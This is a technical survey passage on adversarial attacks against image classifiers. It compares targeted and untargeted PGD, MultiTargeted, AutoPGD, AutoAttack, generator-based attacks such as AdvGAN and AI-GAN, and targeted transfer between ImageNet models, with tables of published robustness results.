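For robustly trained models, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and after an attack within the budget. If clean errors count as successes, this is 100% minus the untargeted success rate, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner remark that an untargeted attack takes less computation than trying every target but is often less accurate. This suggests a stronger test, in which the attacker aims at several wrong classes in turn and counts any wrong label as a success.

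### PGD with random starts, and MultiTargeted

The usual test is untargeted PGD, started from a random point within the budget. The result of a run depends on its starting point, so the attacker repeats the attack from new random points. These repeats are called restarts. The image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed changing the loss at each restart as well. Their attack, MultiTargeted, picks a different wrong class t each time and raises z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus that of the correct class y. To save time, the attacker can try only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.

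Unlike the margin loss for a targeted attack, z_t − z_y leaves out all the other classes. A run aimed at "truck" may end at "dog", and MultiTargeted counts that as a success. Its results are therefore untargeted success rates, even though every run has a target.

### Why a single untargeted loss can stall

Take a classifier with one feature, which the attacker can change by any δ between −1 and 1. The correct class is A, and the logits of the two wrong classes compare with A's as follows:

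z_B − z_A = 0.5δ − 0.6,  z_C − z_A = −δ − 0.6

The attack cannot reach class B, because B's gap is still −0.1 at δ = 1. It can reach class C at δ = −1, where C's gap is 0.4. The untargeted margin loss is the larger of the two gaps. Above δ = 0 the larger gap is B's, so a run that starts there moves to δ = 1 and ends with the label still A. A run that starts below 0 reaches C. Each random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two starts succeeds 75% of the time. Two targeted runs, one for each wrong class, always succeed, because the run aimed at C lowers δ from any starting point. Cross-entropy fails in the same way in this example, but its dividing point is at about δ = 0.46.

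Gowal and colleagues repeated a similar test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, giving the attack two starts. Untargeted PGD found an adversarial example 96.16% of the time when one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. Robust training should make such failures more common, since a good defence leaves few wrong classes within reach.

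Gowal and colleagues also proved that if the logits are linear functions of the image within the budget, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack. The gap between each wrong class's logit and the true class's is then linear and has no false peaks, while the largest of these gaps can have a separate peak for each class. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, which are not linear, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which the untargeted loss does better. They expected targets to help on robustly trained models because earlier work had found that such models behave almost linearly near their training images.

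An attack can also raise the cross-entropy loss without changing the predicted class. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered copies of one image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and the next class 20.24%, so the attack fails with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% but another class has 57.45%, so the attack succeeds with a lower loss, 1.057. The first attack took more probability from the correct class but spread it over too many others, whereas a targeted loss concentrates on one.

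Liu and colleagues found 190 CIFAR-10 images, a small share of the total, on which PGD failed against a robustly trained ResNet-18 but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded. On these images, PGD's failed attempts had a higher average loss than the Carlini-Wagner attack's successful ones.

### Targets compared with restarts at equal cost

Gowal and colleagues tested MultiTargeted on models that Madry and colleagues had trained with PGD examples, and on one trained with TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' variant of this method. On CIFAR-10, untargeted PGD used 180 restarts of 1,000 steps, and MultiTargeted used 20 such restarts for each of the nine wrong classes. On MNIST, both attacks used ten times as many restarts. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

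| Model | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031) | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Madry, MNIST (ε = 0.3) | 88.21% | 88.43% |

MultiTargeted's gains over untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10 are only about half a percentage point, but extra restarts could not easily have produced them. Untargeted PGD stopped improving as restarts were added, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class did better than untargeted PGD with hundreds.

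Ordinary tuning lowered robust accuracy more than adding targets did. The public leaderboard for the TRADES model listed a robust accuracy of 56.53% under a 1,000-step attack, and a tuned PGD attack with 20 restarts of 50 steps reduced it to 54.05%.

On MNIST, untargeted PGD did slightly better than MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the model being far from linear near the test images, which makes trying many starting points more useful than trying many targets. As a check, they trained a smaller MNIST model that behaved more linearly, and MultiTargeted did better on it with the same amount of computation.

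Xie and colleagues trained two versions of the same network to resist attacks on ImageNet, one with extra layers to remove noise. The version with the extra layers looked more robust under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### AutoPGD and the difference-of-logits-ratio loss

PGD also needs a step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. In AutoAttack, Croce and Hein replaced the fixed step with a rule, and called the result AutoPGD:

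1. Start with a step size of 2ε, and carry over part of the previous move at each step.
2. Check progress at set points, which for a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then.
4. After halving, continue from the best point found so far.

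The attack takes large steps early on to explore the allowed region, then small ones to refine the best result. The user chooses only the number of steps.

Their second change was the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z_(1), z_(2) and so on, the attacker raises one of these:

- Untargeted: −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))
- Targeted: −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

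The numerator is the gap to the correct class, and the denominator removes the effect of the model's confidence. For the earlier cat photograph, with logits of 5, 2 and 0, the untargeted loss is −3/5, or −0.6. Doubling the logits changes the margin from −3 to −6 but leaves the loss at −0.6. The targeted version needs a different denominator because the target may be the third-ranked class. In that case, the untargeted denominator would make the loss −1 whatever the logits were, and its gradient would be zero.

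On the 43 models used to compare losses, average robust accuracy was 0.84 percentage points lower with AutoPGD than with the best standard version of PGD when using cross-entropy, and 1.94 points lower when using DLR. Both reductions are smaller than the one from changing the loss.

### How much targeted runs lower robust accuracy

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The first is untargeted AutoPGD with cross-entropy. The two targeted attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and AutoPGD with the DLR loss. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. The targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

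Using targets also reduces the computation FAB needs. Its untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at each step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes.

The table gives Croce and Hein's robust accuracies for the Madry and TRADES models and for models by Ding and colleagues, Kim and Wang, and Engstrom and colleagues. The first three columns of figures are for AutoPGD.

| Model | Cross-entropy, untargeted | DLR, untargeted | DLR, nine targets | Full AutoAttack |
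|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 54.04% | 53.10% | 53.08% |
| Ding, CIFAR-10 | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |
| Madry, MNIST | 90.57% | 89.75% | 90.57% | 88.50% |

With the DLR loss, the targeted attack left robust accuracy lower than the untargeted one did, by 0.94 percentage points on the TRADES model and by 12.48 on Kim and Wang's model. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models. On MNIST, it was weaker on six of nine models, consistent with Gowal and colleagues' result, and Square Attack did best.

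The comparison somewhat favours the targeted version, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted version had five. The extra runs can hardly explain a 12-point gap, but they may explain part of the smaller gaps. On the TRADES model, the gain with equal compute was 0.63 points.

The example with classes A, B and C may not explain the largest gaps either. Adding targets lowered robust accuracy by more than 11 points on three models. On all three, untargeted cross-entropy was a far weaker attack still, leaving robust accuracies of 56% to 71%. Their gradients were probably misleading in other ways too, and a loss that compares only two classes may have been less affected.

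### The best attack for a fixed number of steps

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, limits attacks to 2,000 forward and backward passes, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps. Targeted AutoPGD came first on both datasets for L-infinity distance, with optimality scores of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, compared with 97.5% and 97.0% for the untargeted version. The choice of loss could matter far more than whether the attack was targeted. The untargeted version that scored 97.0% on ImageNet used the DLR loss, while the original code, which used cross-entropy, scored only 39.1%.

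Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with 500 steps. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with MART, another form of adversarial training, PGD had an untargeted success rate of 48.47% and AutoPGD, with ten restarts of 50 steps, had 49.37%. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached 53.70% with the same budget, and their own attack, SDM, reached 54.43%. SDM first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers those of the runners-up one at a time so that a single wrong class can rise. This partly achieves the effect of a targeted loss without fixing the target in advance. Their main comparison does not include targeted AutoPGD as a separate attack, though they report that SDM performs about as well as the full AutoAttack.

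An attack can also alternate between losses within one run. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), switching between cross-entropy and DLR lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.39 percentage points.

Researchers agree less on whether AutoPGD's step-size rule is useful. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that PGD with a fixed step often did as well as AutoPGD or better. Fixed-step PGD often returns to a point it has already visited and then repeats the same cycle. Stopping the attack when this happens saved up to 96% of the computation without changing the result. A cycle shows only that the attack failed with one loss from one starting point, so a targeted attack on the same image might still succeed.

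Doldo and colleagues also report that on ImageNet, fixed-step PGD usually comes within 1% of the robust accuracy from the full suite. The result for the Engstrom model in the table above is less reassuring, since untargeted AutoPGD with cross-entropy fell 3.4 points short of AutoAttack.

The strongest evidence against relying on targets comes from Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They used 17 robustly trained models to choose a mix of attacks for each of three totals, 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, adding whichever run brought the most improvement per pass. They then tested the mixes on 13 other models. The aim was to find the smallest change that caused any misclassification.

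For L-infinity, the 12,000-pass mix used 8,700 passes for random restarts and only 100 for targeted runs. The smaller mixes had no targeted runs. For L2, 4,700 passes went to targeted runs and 4,000 to restarts. For L0, 5,200 went to targeted runs and 5,000 to restarts. The value of targets may therefore depend on the distance measure as well as the model.

Even so, the L-infinity mix did not beat AutoAttack at the standard budgets. Average robust accuracy on the 13 test models was 0.2 percentage points lower under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack never used more than about 6,700 passes. Scionis and colleagues had chosen their mix to do well across all budgets, and by that measure it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models. The differences are small enough that either method is a reasonable test of L-infinity robustness.

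AutoAttack is still in common use, sometimes in a reduced form. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, cuts the other white-box attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting robust accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the public ones, a difference as large as some of the gains from adding targets.

### Targeted success on an undefended model

In *A Brief Comparison Between White Box, Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Bezirganyan and Sergoyan (2022) measured whether the model gave the chosen label. They attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 92.4% accuracy, using every class as a target and budgets of up to 0.5. FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD used L-infinity distance. The fourth attack used Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness moves within an image and how far. This attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which chooses each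 step by solving a simple linear problem over the allowed changes, so it never has to project the image back into range.

The table gives the results at each attack's best budget, with the time to generate an adversarial example.

| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.49% | 55.15% | 0.7 s |
| PGD | 90.22% | 100% | 50 s |
| AutoPGD | 90.00% | 100% | 87 s |
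| Frank-Wolfe | 90.00% | 100% | 338 s |

For three of the attacks, the targeted rate is higher, probably because the ten targets included the correct class. An attack that always reached its target would then produce a wrong label in nine out of ten cases. If FGSM almost always "reached" the correct class, its rate for the nine wrong classes was about 50%, close to the 51% that Carlini and Wagner measured on CIFAR-10.

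FGSM's targeted success did not rise steadily with the perturbation budget, which Bezirganyan and Sergoyan attribute to overshooting. PGD and AutoPGD had practically equal targeted success, as one would expect when both reach every target on an undefended model.

To compare how visible the changes were, the two researchers looked at sample images at the smallest budget that gave at least 80% misclassification. FGSM's changes were easy to see, while PGD's and AutoPGD's were spread evenly and hard to notice. The Frank-Wolfe attack changed only small parts of the image, but more visibly. The researchers judged visibility themselves and did not test it on other viewers. They ranked PGD first overall because it matched AutoPGD's success in less time.

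## AdvGAN and generators for small images

A generator needs the model's gradients only during training, whereas PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack need them for every new image. But the trained generator makes only one attempt at each image and can't adjust the perturbation step by step, as an iterative attack can.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks that turn an image x into an altered image x' with a chosen label t. Training minimises

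β · distance(x', x) + distance(f(x'), r(f(x), t))

Here f(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities, and r turns it into the list the attacker wants. The function r sets the target's probability to 1.5 times the current highest one, then rescales the list to add up to 1. For the earlier cat photograph with "truck" as the target, the desired probabilities are 58.8% for truck, 39.2% for cat and 2.0% for dog. The other classes keep their order, which should limit how much the image has to change.

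On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained ten networks, one per target digit, for each of three designs. Average targeted success was 62% to 69% when β, the weight on similarity to the original image, was 0.010, and 89% to 96% when it was 0.001. The lower β also made the digits less faithful to the originals. At the highest β, they found no 0 that the network could turn into a 1.

The failures were concentrated on certain images. With one design and β at 0.005, the average success rate was 82.5%, and the attack succeeded with all ten networks on 283 of 1,000 digits. If successes on the nine wrong targets had been independent, the expected number would have been only about 180.

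The generators transferred poorly to other classifiers. One that succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own classifier reached the target on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% even against a classifier that differed from the original only in its random starting weights. Training a generator against three classifiers at once raised the rates to 34.7% and 64.1% against two classifiers not used in training.

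### The three parts of AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network. Their method, AdvGAN, is based on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In AdvGAN, the generator G takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The altered image x + G(x) then goes both to the discriminator D and to the attacked model. The full loss is

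L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

- **Attack term.** L_adv is the margin loss with a floor at 0, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack.
- **Realism term.** L_GAN is the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))), where D outputs the probability that an image is an original. Training the discriminator raises this term, and training the generator lowers it. In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a least-squares version that trains more stably.
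- **Size penalty.** L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), with L2 distance. Changes smaller than the limit c cost nothing.

During training, the attacker sends each altered image through the attacked model and passes the gradient back to update the generator, while the attacked model's weights stay fixed. After training, the generator needs only the image x as input. Xiao and colleagues call this a semi-white-box attack because the attacker needs the model's gradients during training but not afterwards. The generator is still specific to that model and to one target class.

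### Targeted success and the loss ablation

Xiao and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and up to 8 out of 256 levels on CIFAR-10. Targeted success was 97.9% and 98.3% on two MNIST networks and 99.3% on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. It was probably 94.7% on a smaller CIFAR-10 ResNet. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) repeats the two CIFAR-10 figures but lists 99.3% for the smaller network, so it seems to have swapped the columns.

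To find out what each term contributes, Xiao and colleagues retrained the generator on MNIST with simpler losses and the same budget:

| Loss | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Attack term plus the L2 size of every change | 86.2% |
| Attack term plus the size penalty above c | 91.1% |
| Attack term, size penalty and discriminator | 98.3% |

The first loss, which resembles Baluja and Fischer's, penalises even tiny changes, so it can discourage the generator from making larger changes that are still within the budget. Penalising only changes above c raised success by 4.9 percentage points.

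Adding the discriminator raised success by another 7.2 points, which is more surprising because requiring realism should make the attack harder. The discriminator may have made training more stable or led the generator to favour changes that work on more images, but the ablation can't separate these explanations. It also gives only one figure per loss, with no spread over repeated runs.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception v3 with 100 ImageNet-style photographs, using a random target for each and a budget of 0.01, and report 100% success. In a test with 500 judgements, people picked the altered image as the more realistic of a pair 49.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The success rate is hard to interpret because each AdvGAN generator serves a single target, and 100 random targets would require roughly 95 different generators.

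### Attacking through a copy of the victim

When the attacker can't obtain the victim's gradients, AdvGAN uses a surrogate trained to imitate the victim's outputs, a procedure called distillation. In static distillation, the attacker trains the copy on ordinary images, fixes it and then trains the generator against it. In dynamic distillation, the attacker alternates between two steps:

1. Train the generator against the current copy.
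2. Send the generator's latest images to the victim, and train the copy to match the victim's outputs on both these and the ordinary images.

The table shows the success rates on the victim.

| Victim | Fixed copy | Updated copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

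With a fixed copy, the attack on CIFAR-10 hardly did better than random labels would. The same generator did much better with the updated copy, so the failure came mainly from the fixed copy, whose predictions matched the victim's on ordinary images but not on altered ones. A generator trained against such a copy can exploit errors that the victim does not share. Consistent with this explanation, the best result with a fixed copy was on model C, whose architecture Xiao and colleagues also used for the copy.

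The updated copy also benefited from extra queries to the victim. A fairer test would have given the fixed copy the same number of additional ordinary images, though these would probably not have closed the 68-point gap on CIFAR-10.

Xiao and colleagues describe the dynamic attack as independent of transferability. It is still transfer in the sense used here, because the generator trains on a surrogate, which the attacker keeps correcting, and attacks a different model. An attacker who cannot query the victim can use only the fixed copy or an unrelated surrogate.

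### The MNIST challenge and defended models

According to AdvGAN's abstract, the attack came first in a public MNIST challenge "with 92.76% accuracy", which is the accuracy the defended network retained. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, asked for altered digits that would give their robustly trained network low accuracy. The network misread 7.24% of AdvGAN's digits in the black-box challenge. Xiao and colleagues' white-box figure of 88.93% is also retained accuracy, so the error rate there was 11.07%. Both error rates are untargeted and include any digits the network would have misread without the attack.

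The runner-up in the black-box challenge, a PGD attack built on three robustly trained copies of the network, reduced accuracy to 93.54%. AdvGAN beat it by 78 digits out of 10,000. In the white-box test, Xiao and colleagues compared AdvGAN with a PGD attack that reduced accuracy to 93.66%. Madry and colleagues reduced it to 89.62% with 50 restarts of PGD on the challenge's own network, which differed from the one Xiao and colleagues used only in its training run. Most of AdvGAN's apparent advantage over PGD may therefore come from a weak PGD baseline.

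Xiao and colleagues also built adversarial examples on ordinary networks and tried them on robustly trained versions. AdvGAN mostly failed, with success rates of 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack also mostly failed, and AdvGAN beat them in 14 of 15 cases.

On CIFAR-10, all three attacks did best against the networks trained with PGD examples, which is odd because this is usually the strongest of the defences tested. The reason could be that such networks tend to misclassify more unaltered images, if the table counts any wrong label as a success.

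### GAP++ and AI-GAN

AdvGAN needs a new generator for each target. In 2020, two groups avoided this by giving the generator the target label as a second input.

*GAP++* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extends GAP, an earlier generator that also handles one target at a time. It replaces the size penalty with a fixed rule that scales the perturbation down whenever it exceeds the budget. The same network also performs untargeted attacks. For these, it receives a row of zeros in place of a label and trains towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

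On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, untargeted GAP++ lowered the accuracy of three classifiers to between 34% and 44%, while FGSM left them at 87% to 88%. Mao and colleagues excluded the Carlini-Wagner attack and other iterative methods because those methods are slow, so their tables do not show how GAP++ compares with stronger attacks.

The targeted results are much weaker. For five target digits on MNIST and a budget of 0.2, GAP++ reached 11.6% to 13.3%, separately trained GAP generators 11.5% to 12.5%, and FGSM 10.8% to 11.4%.

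Even these figures may be too high. Accuracy under FGSM was 93.4%, so at most 6.6% of the images can have received a wrong label, yet its targeted success rate is about 11%. Mao and colleagues probably counted digits that already belonged to the target class, which make up about a tenth of MNIST. An attack that changed nothing would then score about 10%. GAP++ caused errors on about half the images, but at most a quarter of those errors can have produced the target class.

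AI-GAN reports much higher targeted rates. Its discriminator has a second task, to classify altered images correctly, and Bai and colleagues train it on PGD examples so that it becomes hard to fool. The generator must make both the attacked model and this classifier output the target. The average targeted rates against ordinary networks were:

| Dataset | Budget | Average targeted success |
|---|---|---|
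| MNIST, two networks | 0.3 | 99.14% and 98.50% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks | 8/255 | 95.39% and 95.84% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 8/255 | 87.76% |

On MNIST, AI-GAN's success rate was above 96% for every target class. On the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, it ranged from 88.9% to 98.9% across targets. If AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 figures are kept in their original order, AI-GAN did slightly better than AdvGAN on the smaller network and 3.5 points worse on the Wide ResNet. AI-GAN's advantage is that one generator can be used for all ten targets.

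Bai and colleagues compared AI-GAN with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack only on robustly trained networks, again using examples built on the ordinary versions. AI-GAN had a higher success rate than PGD in 10 of 12 cases and the highest of all five attacks in 7. But nine of its 12 rates lie between 9.5% and 12.5%, as do most of PGD's. Bai and colleagues drew targets at random from all the classes, apparently including the correct one. If so, an attack with no effect would again score about 10%, and most of these differences mean little. None of these results compares a generator with PGD or Carlini-Wagner on a model to which both have full access.

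### From ten classes to a thousand

A rate of 95% on ten classes is well above chance, but the task changes with the number of classes. AdvGAN would need 1,000 generators, one for each label, to cover ImageNet. A single generator that takes the target as an input avoids this, but has far more to learn. Ten classes give 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong target, and 1,000 classes give 999,000. If each training image is used once with a random target, CIFAR-10 provides about 550 images per pair and ImageNet about one.

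AI-GAN's results fall by almost eight points from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 with the same budget, although the attacked networks also differ. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, reports success rates of about 90% on a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

Baluja and Fischer trained 20 generators, each to make an ImageNet classifier output one chosen class out of 1,000. They used four target classes, with five combinations of network design and output type for each. Generators that redrew the whole image succeeded 56.6% to 92.1% of the time. Those that only added a perturbation succeeded 43.2% to 85.6% of the time for binoculars, soccer balls and zebras, but only 0.0% and 0.2% of the time for volcanoes.

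All three networks that redrew the image reached the volcano target at least 87% of the time, so it was not a hard target in itself. One design went from 0.2% to 88.1% when Baluja and Fischer had it redraw the image instead of adding a perturbation. They had also tuned their settings on volcanoes alone. The perturbation networks added nearly the same pattern to every image, and training apparently never produced one that worked for volcanoes. An average over ten easy targets could not show such a failure. These networks also had no fixed limit on pixel changes, so their best rates are not comparable with AdvGAN's.

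### Generators that make whole images

A generator can also produce an adversarial image from random noise rather than an existing image. The attacker gives it a class to depict and trains it until the classifier assigns its images to another class. These images have no original to stay close to and no certain true label, so a person has to check that an image meant to be a 3 still looks like a 3.

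Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, first trained an ordinary GAN and then added an attack term. They attacked MNIST classifiers that provably resist small changes to most test digits. For one of these classifiers, they collected images that it mislabelled and asked people what the images showed. In the untargeted case, people saw the intended digit 80% of the time. Unlike the success rates above, this figure leaves out images that failed to fool the classifier.

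One attack on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet used an adapted version of a large pretrained GAN. The untargeted version fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 training steps. The targeted version typically needed about 100 steps before more than 10% of its images received the chosen label. A standard image-quality score usually fell from 70 to 12.

*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) also adapts a pretrained generator, but penalises it when its images differ from those it made before adaptation. On ordinary MNIST networks, its success rates of 98.5% to 99.9% were similar to those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. On networks trained with PGD examples, AT-GAN reached 91% to 99%, compared with 6% to 81% for PGD and 11% to 66% for Carlini-Wagner.

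The comparison on defended networks is uneven because PGD had ten steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.3, which the networks had been trained to resist, while AT-GAN had no such limit. Wang and colleagues also assumed that AT-GAN's images still showed the intended digit, which Dunn and colleagues criticise. Examples transferred between two ordinary networks succeeded 71.5% of the time for AT-GAN and 97.5% for PGD.

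### Why realism conflicts with a distant target

Dunn and colleagues measured how much the realism and attack terms in the training loss conflicted. At each training step, they compared the directions of the two terms' gradients on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). When they trained a GAN from scratch on both terms, the value moved towards −1. Starting from a GAN that already made realistic digits reduced the conflict. They also used the attack term in only a tenth of the steps, because otherwise it dominated training and the images became unrealistic.

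A one-dimensional example shows why the distance to the target matters. Let s be how far the generator moves an image towards the target class, and m the distance at which the label changes. The generator minimises

β · s² + max(m − s, 0)

The attack term pulls with a constant strength of 1 until the label changes, while the realism term pulls back with a strength of 2βs, which grows with the distance s. With β at 0.25, the two balance at s = 2, so the generator can reach a target at m = 1 but stops before reaching one at m = 3, and the label stays the same. Lowering β to 0.1 moves the balance point to s = 5, so the generator reaches both targets. An untargeted attack only has to reach the nearest boundary, so it can succeed with a higher β.

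This matches Baluja and Fischer's results, in which lower values of β raised targeted success and made it possible to turn a 0 into a 1. Dunn and colleagues' generators, which worked very differently, also produced no 0 that was classified as a 1 within the time allowed. The two digits have little shape in common, so a convincing 0 is probably far from any image a classifier would label as a 1.

In the example, the two gradients are exactly opposite at the balance point, as they must be wherever they cancel. A value near −1 therefore confirms that the terms compete, but does not measure how much an attack reduces realism. Dunn and colleagues also did not compare the values for near and distant targets.

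*Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) changes images through a generator's internal features instead of directly through the pixels. On MNIST, it reports 92.86% success for targeted attacks and 90.83% for untargeted ones, which seems to contradict the idea that targeted attacks are harder. On CIFAR-10, it reports 85.74% for targeted attacks and 87.51% for untargeted ones. The targeted rate can be higher because the two rates come from separately trained generators.

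Shukla and Banerjee also gave the generator specific targets when training it for the untargeted attack. They assigned each digit c the wrong label 9 − c, so a 0 had to become a 9 and a 4 had to become a 5, but they counted any wrong label as a success. The assigned class may be distant for some digits.

The results are even weaker evidence because the attacked classifier was the GAN's own discriminator, which Shukla and Banerjee trained to give generated images the target label. For each MNIST target, the success rate and the accuracy on generated images also add up to exactly 100%. Either every generated image received its true label or the target label, or the "targeted" success rate includes images given any wrong label.

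The targeted attack distorted the images more than the untargeted one. On a standard scale of structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, the targeted images scored 0.78 and the untargeted ones 0.85. A second measure implies that the targeted attack's mean squared pixel error was almost three times as large.

### Adversarial examples as an overlap of two distributions

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, describe the same conflict in terms of probability. They build on earlier work that treats an adversarial example as a random draw from a distribution:

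p_adv(x') ∝ exp(−c · f(x', t)) · exp(−D(x, x'))

The function f is an attack loss and D measures the distance from the original. The first factor is large for images that the classifier labels t, and the second for images that resemble x. An image is likely to be drawn only if both factors are large, so adversarial examples lie where the two distributions overlap. The negative logarithm of their product is c · f + D plus a constant, which the L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner attacks minimise. Those attacks look for the most probable image, while this one samples from the whole distribution.

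For a targeted attack the overlap is often small, because x does not show the target class. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is especially small for robust classifiers, since the images they classify most confidently tend to look like real members of the assigned class. An untargeted attack can use the overlap with any wrong class.

To solve this, they widen the second distribution by replacing the single photograph of a particular corgi with a model of that corgi in many poses and settings, built from a few photographs and 30 generated ones. They prove that this brings the distribution closer to the classifier's, as long as the classifier's distribution lies further from the centre on average. In the one-dimensional example, widening the distribution corresponds to lowering β.

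The experiment covered 26 subjects with 30 random ImageNet targets each, and the best of ten samples was kept. Targeted success against a ResNet-50, with full access to the model, was 59.23% when the attack started from a single image and 97.82% when it started from the wider concept. People also judged that the concept-based images preserved the subject better.

DiffAttack, an earlier method that also starts from a single image, reached 84.23%, though with lower image quality, so the small overlap around one image does not always prevent success. The concept-based attack also solves an easier problem than AdvGAN does, because the attacker may choose a new pose and background rather than alter a given picture. The concept-based attack's advantage largely disappeared on other models, where the transfer rate never exceeded 11.54%, even when a target among the classifier's top five guesses counted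 as a success.

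## Making an unseen model choose a given label

An attacker who has neither the victim model's gradients nor its outputs must build the adversarial example on a surrogate model and rely on transfer. On ImageNet classifiers, untargeted examples have transferred well since the first large experiments. Targeted examples almost never transferred with the chosen label until researchers attacked several surrogates at once, ran many more iterations and changed the loss.

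### The first ImageNet transfer tests

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested targeted and untargeted attacks on three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used 100 photographs that all five models classified correctly, so mistakes on the unaltered photographs do not affect the results. For each photograph they chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one. They built each adversarial example on one model and tried it on the other four.

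The main attack ran Adam for 100 iterations with no penalty on distance, and the learning rate controlled the size of the change. The targeted version minimised cross-entropy with the target label. The untargeted version minimised −log(1 − p_y), whose derivative with respect to the true class's logit is p_y, so this gradient is largest when the model is confident in the true class. The root-mean-square change was about 23 of 256 levels, which exceeds the 16-level limit used in later experiments.

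A comparison attack takes a single step of about the same size along the gradient itself. The table gives success rates on the surrogate and on the other four models.

| Attack | Surrogate | Other models | Average on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, untargeted | 100% | 61–95% | 80% |
| Single step, untargeted | 95–99% | 75–93% | 82% |
| Optimisation, targeted | 100% | 0–4% | 1.6% |
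| Single step, targeted | 1% | 0–2% | 0.7% |

The single step transferred as well as full optimisation when any wrong label counted as success. A sign-based step did slightly worse, at 54% to 92%. When the attack aimed for a chosen label, optimisation always worked on the surrogate, but other models almost never predicted that label.

Even with a larger change of about 31 levels, targeted transfer was still 5% at most. Some of the untargeted success needed no surrogate. Random noise of about 23 levels made the models mislabel 14% to 33% of images, but it never produced a target label.

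### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an example that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They averaged the models' probabilities for the target and minimised

−log(a_1 · p_t(model 1) + … + a_k · p_t(model k))

where the weights a_1 to a_k add up to 1. They attacked four models with equal weights and tested the result on the fifth.

| Model left out | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
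|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 95% |

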